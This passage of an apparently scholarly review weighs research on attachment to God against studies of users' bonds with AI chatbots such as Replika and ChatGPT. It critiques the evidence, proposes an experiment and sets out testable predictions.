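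The review covers twelve original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. Impram and Szabo's team concluded that people do form personally meaningful connections with chatbots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The team describes involvement as a wide spectrum, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder. In one of the twelve studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Support is what a safe haven provides, but people also get it from neighbours and online forums, so this result does not establish attachment.

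The studies of Replika and ChatGPT described above show which measurements are missing:

- **Threat.** Nobody frightened users, or followed them through good and bad days, to see whether they then sought the chatbot more than other things they use daily.
- **A close substitute.** The loneliness experiments compared a companion with YouTube and with a stranger. They did not compare a user's own companion with an unfamiliar one that was equally good at conversation.
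- **Preference.** Yang and Oshio asked whether AI was among the figures people would turn to, which leaves open whether it came first or fifteenth.
- **Exploration.** Users described becoming more open or adventurous, but no one gave them a chance to explore and watched what they did.

Another weakness is that Xie and Pentina chose attachment theory after coding their interviews, because it seemed to fit the themes best. That is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but the same 14 interviews cannot also be used to test it.

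Other reviewers have made similar complaints. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026) found eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, of which only three measured it as an emotional relationship and five used frameworks designed for addiction. The problem is older than modern chatbots. Mitchell and Jeon reviewed research on attachment to robots in *Exploring Emotional Connections* (2025), and Dolan describes a review of 30 such studies that found little grounding in established attachment theory.

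There are also simpler explanations for the behaviour. *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems* (2026), a reply to an article that found attachment-like patterns in chatbot use, offers alternatives from research on thinking, learning, romance and families. If learning explains the behaviour, for instance, a user who types out a worry and feels better after a kind reply is more likely to do it again. This would explain daily use and even a preference for the chatbot on bad days, though it would not easily explain why an equally kind chatbot with a different name failed to help.

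Impram and Szabo lost the detailed records of their original search and had to reconstruct the list of studies, which they do not claim is exhaustive. Their review covers twelve studies of very different machines, so it can show that attachment is unproven, but not that the bonds are something other than attachment.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. De Freitas accepts bonds with celebrities and objects as attachments, and his four markers do not include irreplaceability. Replika meets all four fairly easily, and a beloved car might too. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) describes a stricter school of researchers, who think research on AI should keep to the classic definition from human relationships. The stricter definition is more useful here because the predictions about who bonds and how they grieve come from research that uses it.

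Judged by the standard researchers applied to God, the evidence that companion apps serve as attachment figures is stronger for comfort, because experiments have compared the relief they give with the relief from other activities. It is weaker for turning to them under threat, because there are no studies like those of believers in real disasters. For assistants, the evidence is strong only for advice, which is the function least indicative of attachment.

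### Irreplaceable, stronger and wiser

At least one of Xie and Pentina's users described Replika as an irreplaceable family member. Others used it to replace someone else. After a breakup, one man gave his Replika his ex-girlfriend's personality and felt as if she "never left me". He seems to have been attached to her, with the chatbot as a substitute. Another talked to Replika at lunch and in the evenings because he and his wife worked opposite shifts. A third had felt close to his chatbot during the lockdowns but found its replies "annoying" once he could see people again. Xie and Pentina interpret this as an attachment that dissolved when the threat passed, but a child who feels safe goes back to her toys and still loves her father. The man's quick loss of interest looks more like he had stopped using something he no longer needed.

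It is also unclear which part of a chatbot would be irreplaceable: the underlying model, the name and personality, the memory of past conversations, or the app. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* observes that an equally capable assistant "may not feel like the same companion". Suppose a woman moves her companion's name, manner and memories to another company's model and is content with the result. She may still be attached to the character, but the software matters little to her. If she is just as content with a new character that remembers nothing, she was probably never attached.

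In Bowlby's account, an attachment figure should also seem stronger and wiser. Yang and Oshio think AI increasingly fits this description, and the 75% who would count on it for advice suggest that many users find it wise. But some of the Replika users Xie and Pentina interviewed thought of it as a "younger brother" or a "young cousin" because of its curious, simple-minded way of talking. Many felt responsible for its moods and comforted it when it apologised for mistakes, which is caregiving rather than a search for safety.

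Giving care doesn't rule out attachment, since adult partners do both. But in these early studies, the chatbot people felt close to was not the one they looked up to. Those Replika users were talking to a system built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. People could well feel close to a companion with a current assistant's knowledge and also look up to it, so the older findings may understate how many people could now become attached.

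The test of strength is harder for any chatbot to pass. A chatbot can tell a frightened woman which clinic to call, but it cannot drive her there or sit beside her. Believers can trust God to intervene in the world, while most chatbot users know their chatbot is software that a company can change. But when a fear is mostly about shame or uncertainty, being understood and told what to do next may be all the protection a person wants.

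### An experiment that could settle it

De Freitas cites no experiment that exposed users to a threat and then measured whether they turned to their chatbot. Researchers could adapt much of the design from studies of human partners and God. They would need to test long-standing users of a companion app and of an assistant separately, and they should publish their predictions in advance.

The first part would test whether threat brings the chatbot to mind, using the method of Mikulincer, Gillath and Shaver's 2002 experiments. The names participants had to recognise would include those of their chatbot, their partner or closest friend, an acquaintance, and an app they use as often as the chatbot, such as a music service. If the chatbot is an attachment figure, threat should speed up recognition of its name, as it does for the partner's or friend's, but have little effect on recognition of the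 acquaintance's or the app's.

In the second part, participants would be told that they must soon give a speech to a panel of critical strangers, which reliably makes people anxious. They would then be randomly assigned to spend ten minutes talking to their own chatbot, talking to an unfamiliar chatbot running on the same model, texting a friend, or reading a neutral article. The researchers would record participants' heart rates and ask how they felt. The crucial comparison is between the two chatbots, because they are equally capable and kind. If the familiar one calms people more, the bond itself contributes something, but if both work equally well, the comfort comes from the conversation, which any good chatbot can supply.

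A familiar chatbot has an unfair advantage because it has access to the user's history. The researchers could address this by giving the unfamiliar chatbot a summary of past conversations. They could also give some participants their own chatbot under a new name, to test whether comfort depends on the name or the replies.

The third part would test whether a chatbot can serve as a secure base. After the speech, participants would choose between an easy puzzle and a hard one, and between waiting alone and joining a conversation with strangers. They would choose without the chatbot, since a secure base should leave people readier to act on their own. If a chatbot can serve this role, people who had been with their own chatbot should choose the hard puzzle and the conversation more often.

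The best experiment on God and risk-taking found a difference of d = 0.28. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the study would need about 200 people in each group, so the four groups in the second part would require around 800 companion users and another 800 assistant users. On present evidence, the familiar chatbot is more likely to have an advantage among the companion users. If it had the same advantage among people who first used ChatGPT for practical tasks and stayed to talk, the closeness rankings would have badly underestimated how strong these people's bonds with it can be.

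## Which people turn to God for security?

Threat makes many believers think of God, but people differ widely in what they do next. One woman might pray in an ambulance where her equally devout sister would call a friend, and a man who has never been to church might start going a month after his divorce. Attachment researchers have tried to predict such differences from people's relationships with others, starting with two opposing hypotheses.

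Suppose Anna's mother picked her up when she cried, and Ben's mother told him to stop making a fuss. According to the correspondence hypothesis, a person's bond with God mirrors their bonds with people, so as an adult Anna should find it easier than Ben to feel that God loves her. If Ben believes in God at all, he will probably imagine God as distant. According to the compensation hypothesis, people turn to God when human attachment figures fail them, so Ben has more reason than Anna to seek God.

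Kirkpatrick and Shaver proposed both hypotheses in the early 1990s. They based correspondence on Bowlby's internal working models, and compensation on Ainsworth's idea that people find surrogates for inadequate attachment figures. According to Davis and Granqvist, the original compensation hypothesis did not require Ben's bond with God to be secure, so he could pray every night and still doubt that God was listening.

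### Two answers from one dataset

The first tests supported both hypotheses. In their 1990 paper, Kirkpatrick and Shaver grouped adults by how they remembered their relationships with their mothers. Those who remembered an avoidant relationship scored highest on valuing religion for its own sake, seeing God as loving, and believing in a God with whom they had a personal relationship, which looks like compensation. In a 1992 paper using the same dataset, they grouped people by their romantic relationships instead. Secure people reported the strongest religious commitment and the most loving image of God, which looks like correspondence.

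Both results can be true. A woman with a cold mother and an affectionate husband would count as avoidant in the 1990 paper and secure in the 1992 one. Neither hypothesis specified whether the mother or the husband should matter more.

Davis and Granqvist concede that with both hypotheses available, "virtually any empirical finding" except a null result would have confirmed attachment theory. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, and these two hypotheses together ruled out almost nothing. A determined supporter could have explained away even a null result by saying that half the sample had compensated, the other half had corresponded, and the two tendencies had cancelled out.

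### What the parents believed

In 1999, Granqvist and his colleague Berit Hagekull proposed a revised theory, the socialised correspondence hypothesis. They reasoned that a child who trusts her parents is more willing to learn from them, and that what she learns about God depends on what they believe. A securely attached daughter of devout Catholics should therefore tend to become a Catholic who feels secure with God, while one raised by atheists should tend to become an atheist with no bond with God.

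Combined with compensation, this gives a different prediction for each kind of upbringing. Davis and Granqvist's account of the research suggests the following pattern:

| | Religious parents | Non-religious parents |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure attachment to parents** | Usually keeps the parents' religion and feels secure with God | Usually stays non-religious |
| **Insecure attachment to parents** | More likely to leave the parents' religion, or to stay and feel insecure with God | More likely to convert suddenly, especially in a crisis |

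The table's predictions are an improvement because they can be tested. If secure children of atheists converted suddenly as often as insecure ones did, that would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also explains how security could go with more religion in one family and less in another.

The evidence on religious families is consistent with this. Cherniak and colleagues report that among people with very religious parents, those who remember more responsive care are more religious. But people's religiosity could also affect how they remember their parents' care. A boy who stops going to Mass at sixteen may argue with his parents about it for two years, and remember them as cold partly because of the arguments.

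Other evidence supports the original idea that people's expectations of others carry over to God. Davis and Granqvist cite studies of American students and Italian priests in which securely attached people tended to feel secure with God, and studies of Turkish Muslims and Polish Catholics in which insecure people tended not to. Most of these studies measured attachment to other people and to God at about the same time, so an unhappy week could have made someone gloomier about both her husband and God.

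Better evidence comes from the Adult Attachment Interview, in which researchers ask people about their childhoods and score how coherent their answers are. Someone who calls her father wonderful but cannot recall a single kind thing he did would not score as secure. In an unpublished study that Cherniak and colleagues describe, people whose interviews suggested sensitive parents gave more coherent and benevolent accounts of God three years later. Another study found that children felt God was closer if their mothers had scored as secure in the interview. This link cannot come from one person answering two similar questions in the same mood, because the security scores came from the mothers rather than the children.

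### Two kinds of compensation

Davis and Granqvist now treat correspondence, socialised correspondence and compensation as three "facets" that can occur together in one person. They also distinguish two kinds of compensation. Dispositional compensation is a lasting habit of turning to God or religion to make up for insecure attachment to people. Ben, for example, might have relied on God since he was fifteen because he trusts nobody else. Situational compensation is a response to a particular crisis, such as an illness or a death, and it can happen to anyone. Anna might start praying when her husband is in intensive care.

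The division is sensible because secure people sometimes lose the person who made them feel secure, but it brings back part of the old problem. Davis and Granqvist write that compensation now covers people with or without an insecure past, an insecure present, a religious childhood or a current religion, which includes everybody. If Ben turns to God, his disposition explains it, and if Anna does, her situation explains it. If Ben does not turn to God, that counts as correspondence.

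Davis and Granqvist's own example, Abraham Lincoln, shows how easily several explanations can be applied to one person. Lincoln's kind and devout mother died when he was nine, and his father was violent. In his twenties and thirties he was notorious for attacking Christianity, which they interpret as insecure correspondence. In 1850 his small son Edward died, and the Lincolns began attending the church of a minister who had comforted them. After another son, Willie, died in 1862, Lincoln prayed daily. They call this turn to religion dispositional compensation, but they attribute the kind of faith he came to hold partly to his mother's influence, which is socialised correspondence.

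Each interpretation is plausible, but together they would have fit almost any life Lincoln might have led. If he had stayed an atheist, the first alone would have explained it. It is also hard to see why his return to religion counts as dispositional, since it followed the deaths of two of his children.

Mother Teresa is an even more awkward case. She had loving parents and a devout mother, and for years she felt close to God, as correspondence predicts. But from 1948 until her death in 1997, she felt for long periods that God had abandoned her. Davis and Granqvist present this as situational compensation, although for much of that time God seemed to be the missing attachment figure.

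Case histories can illustrate a theory, but they can't test it when the theorist labels the person after reading the biography. A test needs predictions that someone could make in advance, and the literature contains three. Insecure people's religious changes should be more sudden, cluster around losses and other crises, and more often lead away from their parents' beliefs.

### Sudden and gradual conversions

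Psychologists of religion had long disagreed about what a typical conversion looks like. In 1902 William James described two kinds. Those of the "sick soul" come suddenly, in distress, and transform the person, while those of the "healthy minded" are gradual and change the person less. Later researchers tended to study one kind and neglect the other. *Attachment Theory and Religious Conversions* (Granqvist, 2003) proposed that both descriptions were right but applied to different people, the sick souls being insecurely attached and the healthy minded securely attached.

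Granqvist and Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Religious Conversion and Perceived Childhood Attachment*, combined eleven questionnaire studies from several countries, with 1,465 people in total. Sudden conversions were associated with memories of insecure attachment to parents, while gradual religious changes and non-sudden conversions were associated with memories of secure attachment. Both effects were small to medium.

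To illustrate effects of that size, suppose 10 in every 100 securely attached people had a sudden conversion at some point. By the usual conventions, a small effect would mean that about 14 in 100 insecure people had one, and a medium effect about 22. Most insecure people, who make up about half of all adults by Davis and Granqvist's estimate, would never have one.

The bigger worry is that people described their childhoods after they had converted. Many churches encourage converts to tell the story of how lost they were before they found God. Converts who have told this story many times may sincerely remember their childhoods as bleaker than they were. People who gradually adopted their parents' faith have no such story to tell, and may remember their parents fondly because they still go to church together. These biases in memory would produce the pattern that Granqvist and Kirkpatrick found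 even if childhood attachment had no effect on conversion.

Studies of people outside traditional churches have had similar findings and similar weaknesses. Buxant, Saroglou and Tesser surveyed 204 people at conferences on spirituality and self-development, and found that they reported more insecure childhoods than the general population. But people who attend self-development events have probably thought more than most about what was wrong with their childhoods, which may have affected their answers.

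Granqvist and Hagekull (2000) surveyed 156 students at Uppsala University in Sweden for *Religiosity, Adult Attachment, and Why "Singles" are More Religious*. Davis and Granqvist cite the study as evidence that people without a partner use God as a substitute. But a devout student in a secular country may be single because few of the people she meets share her beliefs.

### Measuring attachment first

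Measuring attachment before people's religion changes avoids relying on childhood memories that the change may have altered. In *God as a substitute attachment figure*, Kirkpatrick (1998) surveyed 1,126 college students, and 297 of them again about four months later. At the start, students who thought well of both themselves and other people had the most positive images of God and relationships with God. But the students who became more religious over the following months tended to be those who had thought badly of themselves and well of others.

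So the same study again supported both hypotheses, but this time there is a good explanation, because the first result is about what a relationship with God is like and the second is about who starts or deepens one. A lonely student who doubts that anyone could love her has a motive to seek God, and may still have that doubt after she finds him. Anna and Ben can both fit the same theory if Anna has the happier relationship with God and Ben is more likely to have begun his recently.

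Thinking badly of oneself and well of others roughly corresponds to attachment anxiety without avoidance. It makes sense that people with this pattern would turn to God, because anxious people want closeness and avoidant people try to do without it. But this finding doesn't match the 1990 result, in which the people who stood out remembered avoidant relationships with their mothers. If anxious insecurity predicts religion in one study and avoidant insecurity does in another, "insecure people turn to God" is too vague a prediction. The results may differ because one study measured how unsure people felt of themselves at nineteen, while the other measured how cold they remembered their mothers being.

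Other studies followed people for longer or through a particular loss. Davis and Granqvist list Kirkpatrick's 1997 longitudinal study of adult women among those linking insecurity to sudden conversion or a sudden increase in religiousness. In 2003, Granqvist and Hagekull reported that insecure adolescents were especially likely to become more religious after a romantic breakup. A breakup suits the theory well because it removes someone who may have been an attachment figure. However, it also leaves a teenager with more free time, which a church youth group could fill.

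*Attachment Predicts Adolescent Conversions at Young Life Religious Summer Camps* (2012) reports a harder test, in two studies at Christian summer camps in the United States. In the first, researchers analysed 162 adolescents' accounts of their faith, and the results supported both hypotheses. In the second, they asked 240 adolescents before camp about their parents and after camp about their religion. After camp, 138 reported a gradual conversion and 21 a sudden one. Those who had felt secure with their parents were more likely to report a gradual conversion, as correspondence predicts, but insecurity did not predict sudden conversion.

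Granqvist had called for this kind of study in 2003, and its results did not support compensation. The first study's support for compensation came from accounts converts gave after their conversion, and it disappeared when researchers measured attachment beforehand. This would be expected if converts had been remembering their past as worse than it was.

The failure is not decisive, because the study had only 21 sudden converts. If about half the campers were insecure, a study of this size would have had roughly an even chance of detecting a medium effect and only about one chance in eight of detecting a small one. A camp may also be a poor place to look for compensation, because a week of singing, friends and talks about Jesus could lead even a happy teenager to convert suddenly.

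### People who leave religion

Compensation is supposed to explain why people turn to God. *Apostasy and Conversion* (Greenwald, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2021) examined whether similar processes occur when people leave religion. It measured attachment anxiety, avoidance and reasons for changing among 280 Israeli Jews who had either become religious or left religion.

Attachment had much the same associations with religious change in both directions. People high in anxiety described more sudden changes, a stronger rejection of their parents' level of religion, and more motives related to emotional compensation. Avoidant people were less likely to describe exploring ideas or being influenced by others. Cherniak and colleagues add that secure people had explored religious ideas more thoroughly, and that their changes tended to bring them to their parents' level of religion.

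This supports the prediction about parents, and it is some of the best evidence that compensation and socialisation are different processes. But it makes it harder to argue that compensators are looking for God in particular. A young man who leaves an ultra-Orthodox community is not obviously seeking comfort from God. He may be looking for it in new friends, a girlfriend, or the feeling of having finally become himself. This evidence suggests that anxious people are prone to sudden changes in how they live, and that God is one of several places where they look for security.

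The changes did not seem to bring much peace to people with more compensatory motives. In both groups, they reported lower well-being, and their attachment anxiety was more strongly linked to distress. People who described being influenced by those around them reported higher well-being, and their anxiety was less strongly linked to distress. Greenwald and colleagues measured well-being only after the change, so an anxious convert may be happier than before and still less happy than other people. Unhappy people may also be more inclined to describe their past decisions as attempts to escape unhappiness.

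Everyone in the sample had changed religion, so the study also cannot show whether insecure people change more often, only that they describe the change differently.

### Widowhood

The death of a husband or wife takes away many adults' main attachment figure, whether they were secure or not, so it is a good test of situational compensation if researchers have data on the couple from before the death. *Religion and emotional compensation* (Brown, Nesse and colleagues, 2004) used a study of older couples that had asked about religion while both partners were alive. It followed 103 people who were later widowed, assessing them 6, 24 and 48 months after the death, and compared them with similar people whose spouses had not died.

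Widowed people were more likely than the others to say their religious or spiritual beliefs had become more important. Those whose beliefs became more important also grieved less, and insecure people benefited most. Their depression did not change, however. Davis and Granqvist describe a benefit to mental health as well as grief, which overstates this result.

Of the studies here, this one gives the clearest evidence that loss makes people more religious. It didn't rely on people's memories of how religious they were before the death, and the comparison group makes it unlikely that aging explains the change. Secure and insecure people both became more religious, as the situational version of compensation predicts.

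It is less certain why the insecure participants gained most. They may have had fewer people to rely on, so God made a bigger difference. They may also have been grieving more intensely at the start, which left more room to improve. Each comparison involves few people, because the 103 participants were divided into secure and insecure groups and then by whether they became more religious.

It is also unclear whether the comfort came from a relationship with God, since the measure was the importance of religious beliefs, not closeness to God. A widower who returns to church also gets Sunday lunch, a choir, and neighbours who notice when he is missing. To separate these benefits from an attachment to God, researchers would need to compare people who prayed alone with people who came mostly for the company.

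Finding comfort in grief is also a smaller change than becoming secure. In a 2010 review, Granqvist and colleagues suggested that insecure people might eventually earn security through a relationship with God. According to Cherniak and colleagues, no systematic study had tested this by 2021. Granqvist later thought that it can happen, but only in exceptional cases, because people's negative expectations usually linger. That would explain how Ben could find real comfort in prayer at a bad time and still be just as wary of people a year later.

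### How much one relationship reveals about another

Most of this research comes from Christians and Jews in the United States, Sweden, Italy and Israel. Some studies cover Muslims, and Davis and Granqvist describe attachment-like bonds in Hinduism and other traditions, but the evidence on conversion is much narrower. These predictions depend heavily on local circumstances. Socialised correspondence will often predict that secure children grow up without God in Sweden, where many parents are not religious, but will usually predict that they grow up religious in a devout American town. Cherniak and colleagues also note that religion is more strongly linked to mental health where life is stressful and the state offers less help, so people in a generous welfare state may have less to compensate for.

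Even within one culture, a person's attachments differ from one another more than popular accounts suggest. Davis and Granqvist report that correlations between someone's attachments in different relationships are usually between .10 and .30. If you knew that a man was more secure with his wife than most husbands are, and guessed that he was also more secure than most people with his best friend, correlations of that size mean you would be right between 53% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

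Attachments also change. Davis and Granqvist report that people's security with their romantic partners correlates at only about .30 with the same measure a year later. A student's answers about her boyfriend in her first year are therefore a weak guide to how she will feel about him in her second, let alone how she will feel about God decades later. Adults' security with their parents is much more stable, with correlations of .80 or higher over the same period, so it should better predict how they relate to God, and perhaps also to chatbots.

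## Which users should become attached to a chatbot, and which do?

One of a person's relationships is a poor guide to another, so predictions about who will become attached to a chatbot are unlikely to be very accurate. Research on attachment to God still suggests what to look for, but for years psychologists could fit almost any result to either the correspondence or the compensation hypothesis. The table therefore pairs each prediction about chatbots with a result that would count against it.

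| Hypothesis | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correspondence** | People who are anxious with others are anxious with the chatbot too, and avoidant people keep it at a distance | No link between the two in a sample large enough to detect a small one |
| **Socialised correspondence** | Secure people use chatbots much as their family and friends do | Insecure people resemble their family and friends just as closely |
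| **Dispositional compensation** | Insecure people take up a chatbot suddenly and intensely, often at a transition such as a breakup | Insecurity measured beforehand does not predict who does this |
| **Situational compensation** | After a loss, secure and insecure people alike turn to a chatbot more, and many stop as the grief eases | Bereaved people turn to it no more than similar people who have lost nobody |

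If an anxious man confides in a chatbot every night, his behavior is evidence for the compensation hypothesis, but it supports the correspondence hypothesis only if he also worries about what the chatbot thinks of him.

All four predictions are inferences from research on religion and human relationships. Studies of chatbot users bear on the predictions about correspondence and, less directly, dispositional compensation. None of the studies described here tested the predictions about family habits or loss.

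### A widow and a student

Ruth is 71 and has been happily married for forty years. She has a daughter she trusts and two close friends. Her daughter plans meals with ChatGPT, so Ruth does too, as socialised correspondence predicts for a secure person. Then her husband dies. She can't sleep and doesn't want to wake her daughter at three in the morning, so she starts telling the chatbot about him, which is an example of situational compensation. If the chatbot gives a clumsy answer, she rephrases the question and doesn't wonder whether it has grown tired of her. By the following spring she sleeps better and is mostly asking about recipes again.

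Leo, who is 20, spent a year worrying that his girlfriend would leave him, and now she has. His friends use chatbots only for coursework, but within days he is talking to one for hours every night, as dispositional compensation predicts. Correspondence predicts that he will ask it whether he is boring and whether it would rather talk to someone else. Because his insecurity is a lasting disposition, he may use the chatbot less if he finds a new girlfriend, but not stop.

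A researcher who surveyed Ruth and Leo in the first week could not distinguish them by hours of use, because both would be grieving and typing at night. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) notes that similar amounts of use can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central way of coping with distress. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to know what each was like before the loss and what each was doing a year later.

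### Where the comparison with God breaks down

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways chatbots resemble deities. Chatbots seem to know almost everything, have no body, and are available at any hour for a private conversation. But they also differ from God in ways that should change the predictions.

The most important difference between a chatbot and God is that the chatbot visibly answers. A believer who expects rejection can read God's silence as rejection, which is why Mikulincer and Shaver argue that a relationship with God cannot correct such expectations. Leo may expect the chatbot to be sick of him, but it replies warmly within seconds, and does so again the next night. Correspondence should therefore be weaker for chatbots than for God, and weakest among people who have used one for a long time. A chatbot's answers can also be visibly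 bad. A believer can take an unanswered prayer to mean "not yet", but a user can easily see when a chatbot has missed the point of a message about a dead husband.

A company sells access to its chatbot and controls what it says. Churches also want people to come back and ask them for donations, but they don't write God's replies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* that many companion apps' business models depend on users becoming attached. They also imagine a chatbot that detects a user's need for reassurance and then puts the rest of the conversation behind a paywall. If insecure people use a product intensely, its design may therefore be as much the cause as their disposition. Evidence for dispositional compensation would be more convincing if insecure people behaved the same way with products that make money differently.

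The company can also change the chatbot overnight, whereas Christians, for example, generally believe that God does not change. Someone whose companion has a different personality after an update has good reason to fear abandonment, although Yang and Oshio thought AI users had little. Correspondence then predicts that this fear will be most common among anxious people who have been through such a change.

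People who turn to God often join a congregation. Some Replika users meet in online forums, but most chatbots don't come with a community. Parents will therefore probably pass on chatbot habits less reliably than religion, because there is no equivalent of taking a child to Mass every Sunday, and many parents started using chatbots at the same time as their children. Friends may have more influence than parents. Ruth will probably also find it easier to stop using her chatbot than a widow in a church choir would find it to stop going to church, because no one will call Ruth to ask why she was absent.

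Users also know that a chatbot is a machine, while believers think God is real and cares about them. An attachment figure has to seem alive, so both correspondence and compensation should be strongest in people who tend to see the chatbot as a living being, and weak or absent in people who never do.

### Anxious users

That last idea has some support. *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Heng and Zhang, 2025) reports a survey of 504 Chinese adults, with an average age of 22.5, conducted in March and April 2024. The survey measured anxiety in close relationships, emotional attachment to conversational AI, the tendency to see AI as human (with statements such as "I think AI is alive"), and problematic use, such as having tried and failed to cut down.

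People who were more anxious in their relationships reported a stronger emotional attachment to AI (r = .50) and more problematic use (r = .48). A correlation of .50 means that someone more anxious than average has about a two in three chance of being more attached to AI than average. Seeing AI as human predicted emotional attachment even better than anxiety did (r = .69).

The two also worked together. Among people who readily saw AI as human, each extra point of anxiety on a five-point scale went with an extra 0.65 points of emotional attachment on a seven-point scale. Among people who did not, the increase was only about 0.24. (Heng and Zhang print 0.006 for this group, but that appears to be a copying error, because their other results imply 0.24.)

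The correlations are probably too high, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting and some people tend to agree with any statement. Emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at .80, so the two questionnaires may largely measure the same thing. The paper also shows signs of carelessness, since the men and women in the sample add up to 509. Heng and Zhang did not separate companion apps from assistants, so Leo's choice of product might matter more than their results suggest.

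Wang and colleagues studied only an assistant, ChatGPT. They surveyed 168 users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 short messages from those who supplied usable chat histories. Anxiety about romantic partners correlated at .40 with emotional engagement, which covered feeling understood by ChatGPT, feeling relief after discussing personal matters, and finding it easier to confide in than people. About 39% of participants said they found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people. Anxious participants also used more emotional words and referred to themselves more often, although they may write that way to everyone.

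This is good evidence that attachment anxiety affects how people experience an assistant, even when they use it mostly for homework. It is not evidence that anxious people use an assistant more intensely, since anxious participants sent about as many messages as anyone else (r = .05). *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction* (Hsieh and Oh, 2024) likewise found no clear relation between attachment style and how often 322 people used ChatGPT.

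These results count only mildly against dispositional compensation. Some of the chat histories covered three years, so two weeks of heavier use during heartbreak would barely change the total. The most insecure people may also have gone to companion apps, where a study of ChatGPT users would miss them.

Wang and colleagues also did not show that anxious users are more dependent, although their introduction describes "increased dependence". Their only survey question about dependence was whether people worried about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks, and anxiety did not clearly predict the answer. The question would also miss people who are dependent but don't worry about it.

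To see what people were writing about, Wang and colleagues read 100 messages from ten very anxious users and 100 from ten very avoidant ones. They classed 13 of the anxious users' messages as self-expression, including "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it", and seven of the avoidant users' messages, including a request for a list of hobbies. A difference of 13 to 7 could easily arise by chance, and one student could have written ten of the 13.

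Hsieh and Oh's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that anxious people feel closer to ChatGPT. They asked participants how understanding and caring it seemed, and anxious people's ratings did not differ reliably from anyone else's, possibly because sorting participants into three groups discarded information about how anxious each person was. The software had also changed between the studies, as about half the ChatGPT replies in Wang and colleagues' transcripts came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after Hsieh and Oh had published their study.

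### Are they anxious with the chatbot?

The evidence so far concerns the strength of anxious people's bonds with chatbots, but correspondence predicts that they will be anxious within those bonds. The most direct test is Yang and Oshio's, which found a correlation of .17 between anxiety toward people and anxiety toward AI. That is within the usual range for two human relationships. With 242 participants, however, the true figure could be from about .05 to .29, so the result supports correspondence, but only weakly.

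Hsieh and Oh asked participants what they would write to ChatGPT after a disappointing report. Anxious participants more often asked for comfort, and one apologised for bothering it. Another asked permission to talk about stress, then added, "I understand that you are a robot not capable of love." Hsieh and Oh noticed this pattern by reading the answers rather than through a statistical test, and the situation was imaginary. The examples suggest that people bring anxious habits to conversations with a chatbot, which they could do without being attached to it.

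Neuroticism, a general tendency toward negative emotions such as worry and sadness, may be the real cause of these links, rather than attachment anxiety. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study of this trait. Davis and Granqvist report that people high in attachment anxiety also tend to be high in neuroticism, and neither Heng and Zhang nor Wang and colleagues controlled for it. Leo might turn to a chatbot because he worries about everything, including his exams and his health. To rule this out, a study would have to show that fear of abandonment predicts the bond even among people who are equally prone to worry.

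The direction of cause is also uncertain. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) warns that one-off surveys cannot show whether distress came before or after a person's use of AI. For example, a student who spends every evening with a chatbot may start to feel less sure of his friends as a result. The summer-camp study of conversion is another reason for caution, because the link with insecurity disappeared when researchers measured attachment beforehand.

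### Avoidant users

If the correspondence hypothesis is right, avoidant people should keep a chatbot at a distance, as they do other people. Yang and Oshio found no sign of this (r = .00), though their sample was too small to rule out a correlation of up to about .13. In Wang and colleagues' survey, avoidant people trusted ChatGPT's information slightly less than others did and were less likely to feel that it had made them more capable, but avoidance was unrelated to emotional engagement.

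In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) found that avoidant students confided in ChatGPT. They interviewed seven undergraduates: three who called themselves secure, three avoidant, and one a mixture. The secure students used ChatGPT alongside the people they relied on. One said of a partner, "I wouldn't replace conversations with her with conversations with an AI". The avoidant students used it to avoid sharing their feelings with other people. One participant said they might be using AI "as a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable".

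Seven interviews can only suggest an explanation. Lin and Hou also explained the attachment styles to the students and asked them to choose one before discussing AI, so a student who had just called himself avoidant may have described his use of ChatGPT to match. No participant had an anxious attachment style. Participants also had to be in a relationship, which would have excluded both Leo and Ruth.

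Hsieh and Oh report a similar hint, since everyone who named emotional support as their main reason for using ChatGPT was avoidant. But nearly half their sample was avoidant, so this could be chance if few people gave that reason. For example, three people picked at random from the sample would all be avoidant about one time in nine.

If the pattern is real, a plausible explanation is that avoidant people can tell a chatbot things without having to feel close to it, because it is unlikely to reject them and they don't have to give it anything in return. Being useful in this way would not make the chatbot an attachment figure.

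The theory would again be impossible to refute if we explained a correlation of zero by saying that some avoidant people compensate with a chatbot, others avoid it, and the two groups cancel out. A better approach is to ask avoidant people who confide in a chatbot whether any other chatbot would do. If they say yes and switch happily, they are protecting their distance from people, as the correspondence hypothesis predicts.

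### Do chatbots fill a gap left by God?

In two surveys of US adults, with 348 and 347 participants, Zheng and colleagues found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (r = .31 and .33). Compensation might seem to predict the opposite, that people without God will turn to AI instead.

The main reason seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice from all kinds of sources. Zheng and colleagues also asked how often participants sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. This general habit accounted for 81% of the link between religious behaviour and asking AI in the first survey, and 66% in the second. In one analysis, the link was strongest among people with good access to other sources of advice, which is hard to explain if the chatbot replaces those sources. That result did not hold for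 the other measures of religiosity and interest in AI advice, so it deserves less weight.

Part of this may only reflect how people answer surveys. Participants used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", to report how often they prayed, asked friends and asked AI. Someone who tends to choose high numbers would appear to pray a lot and to consult both friends and AI a lot.

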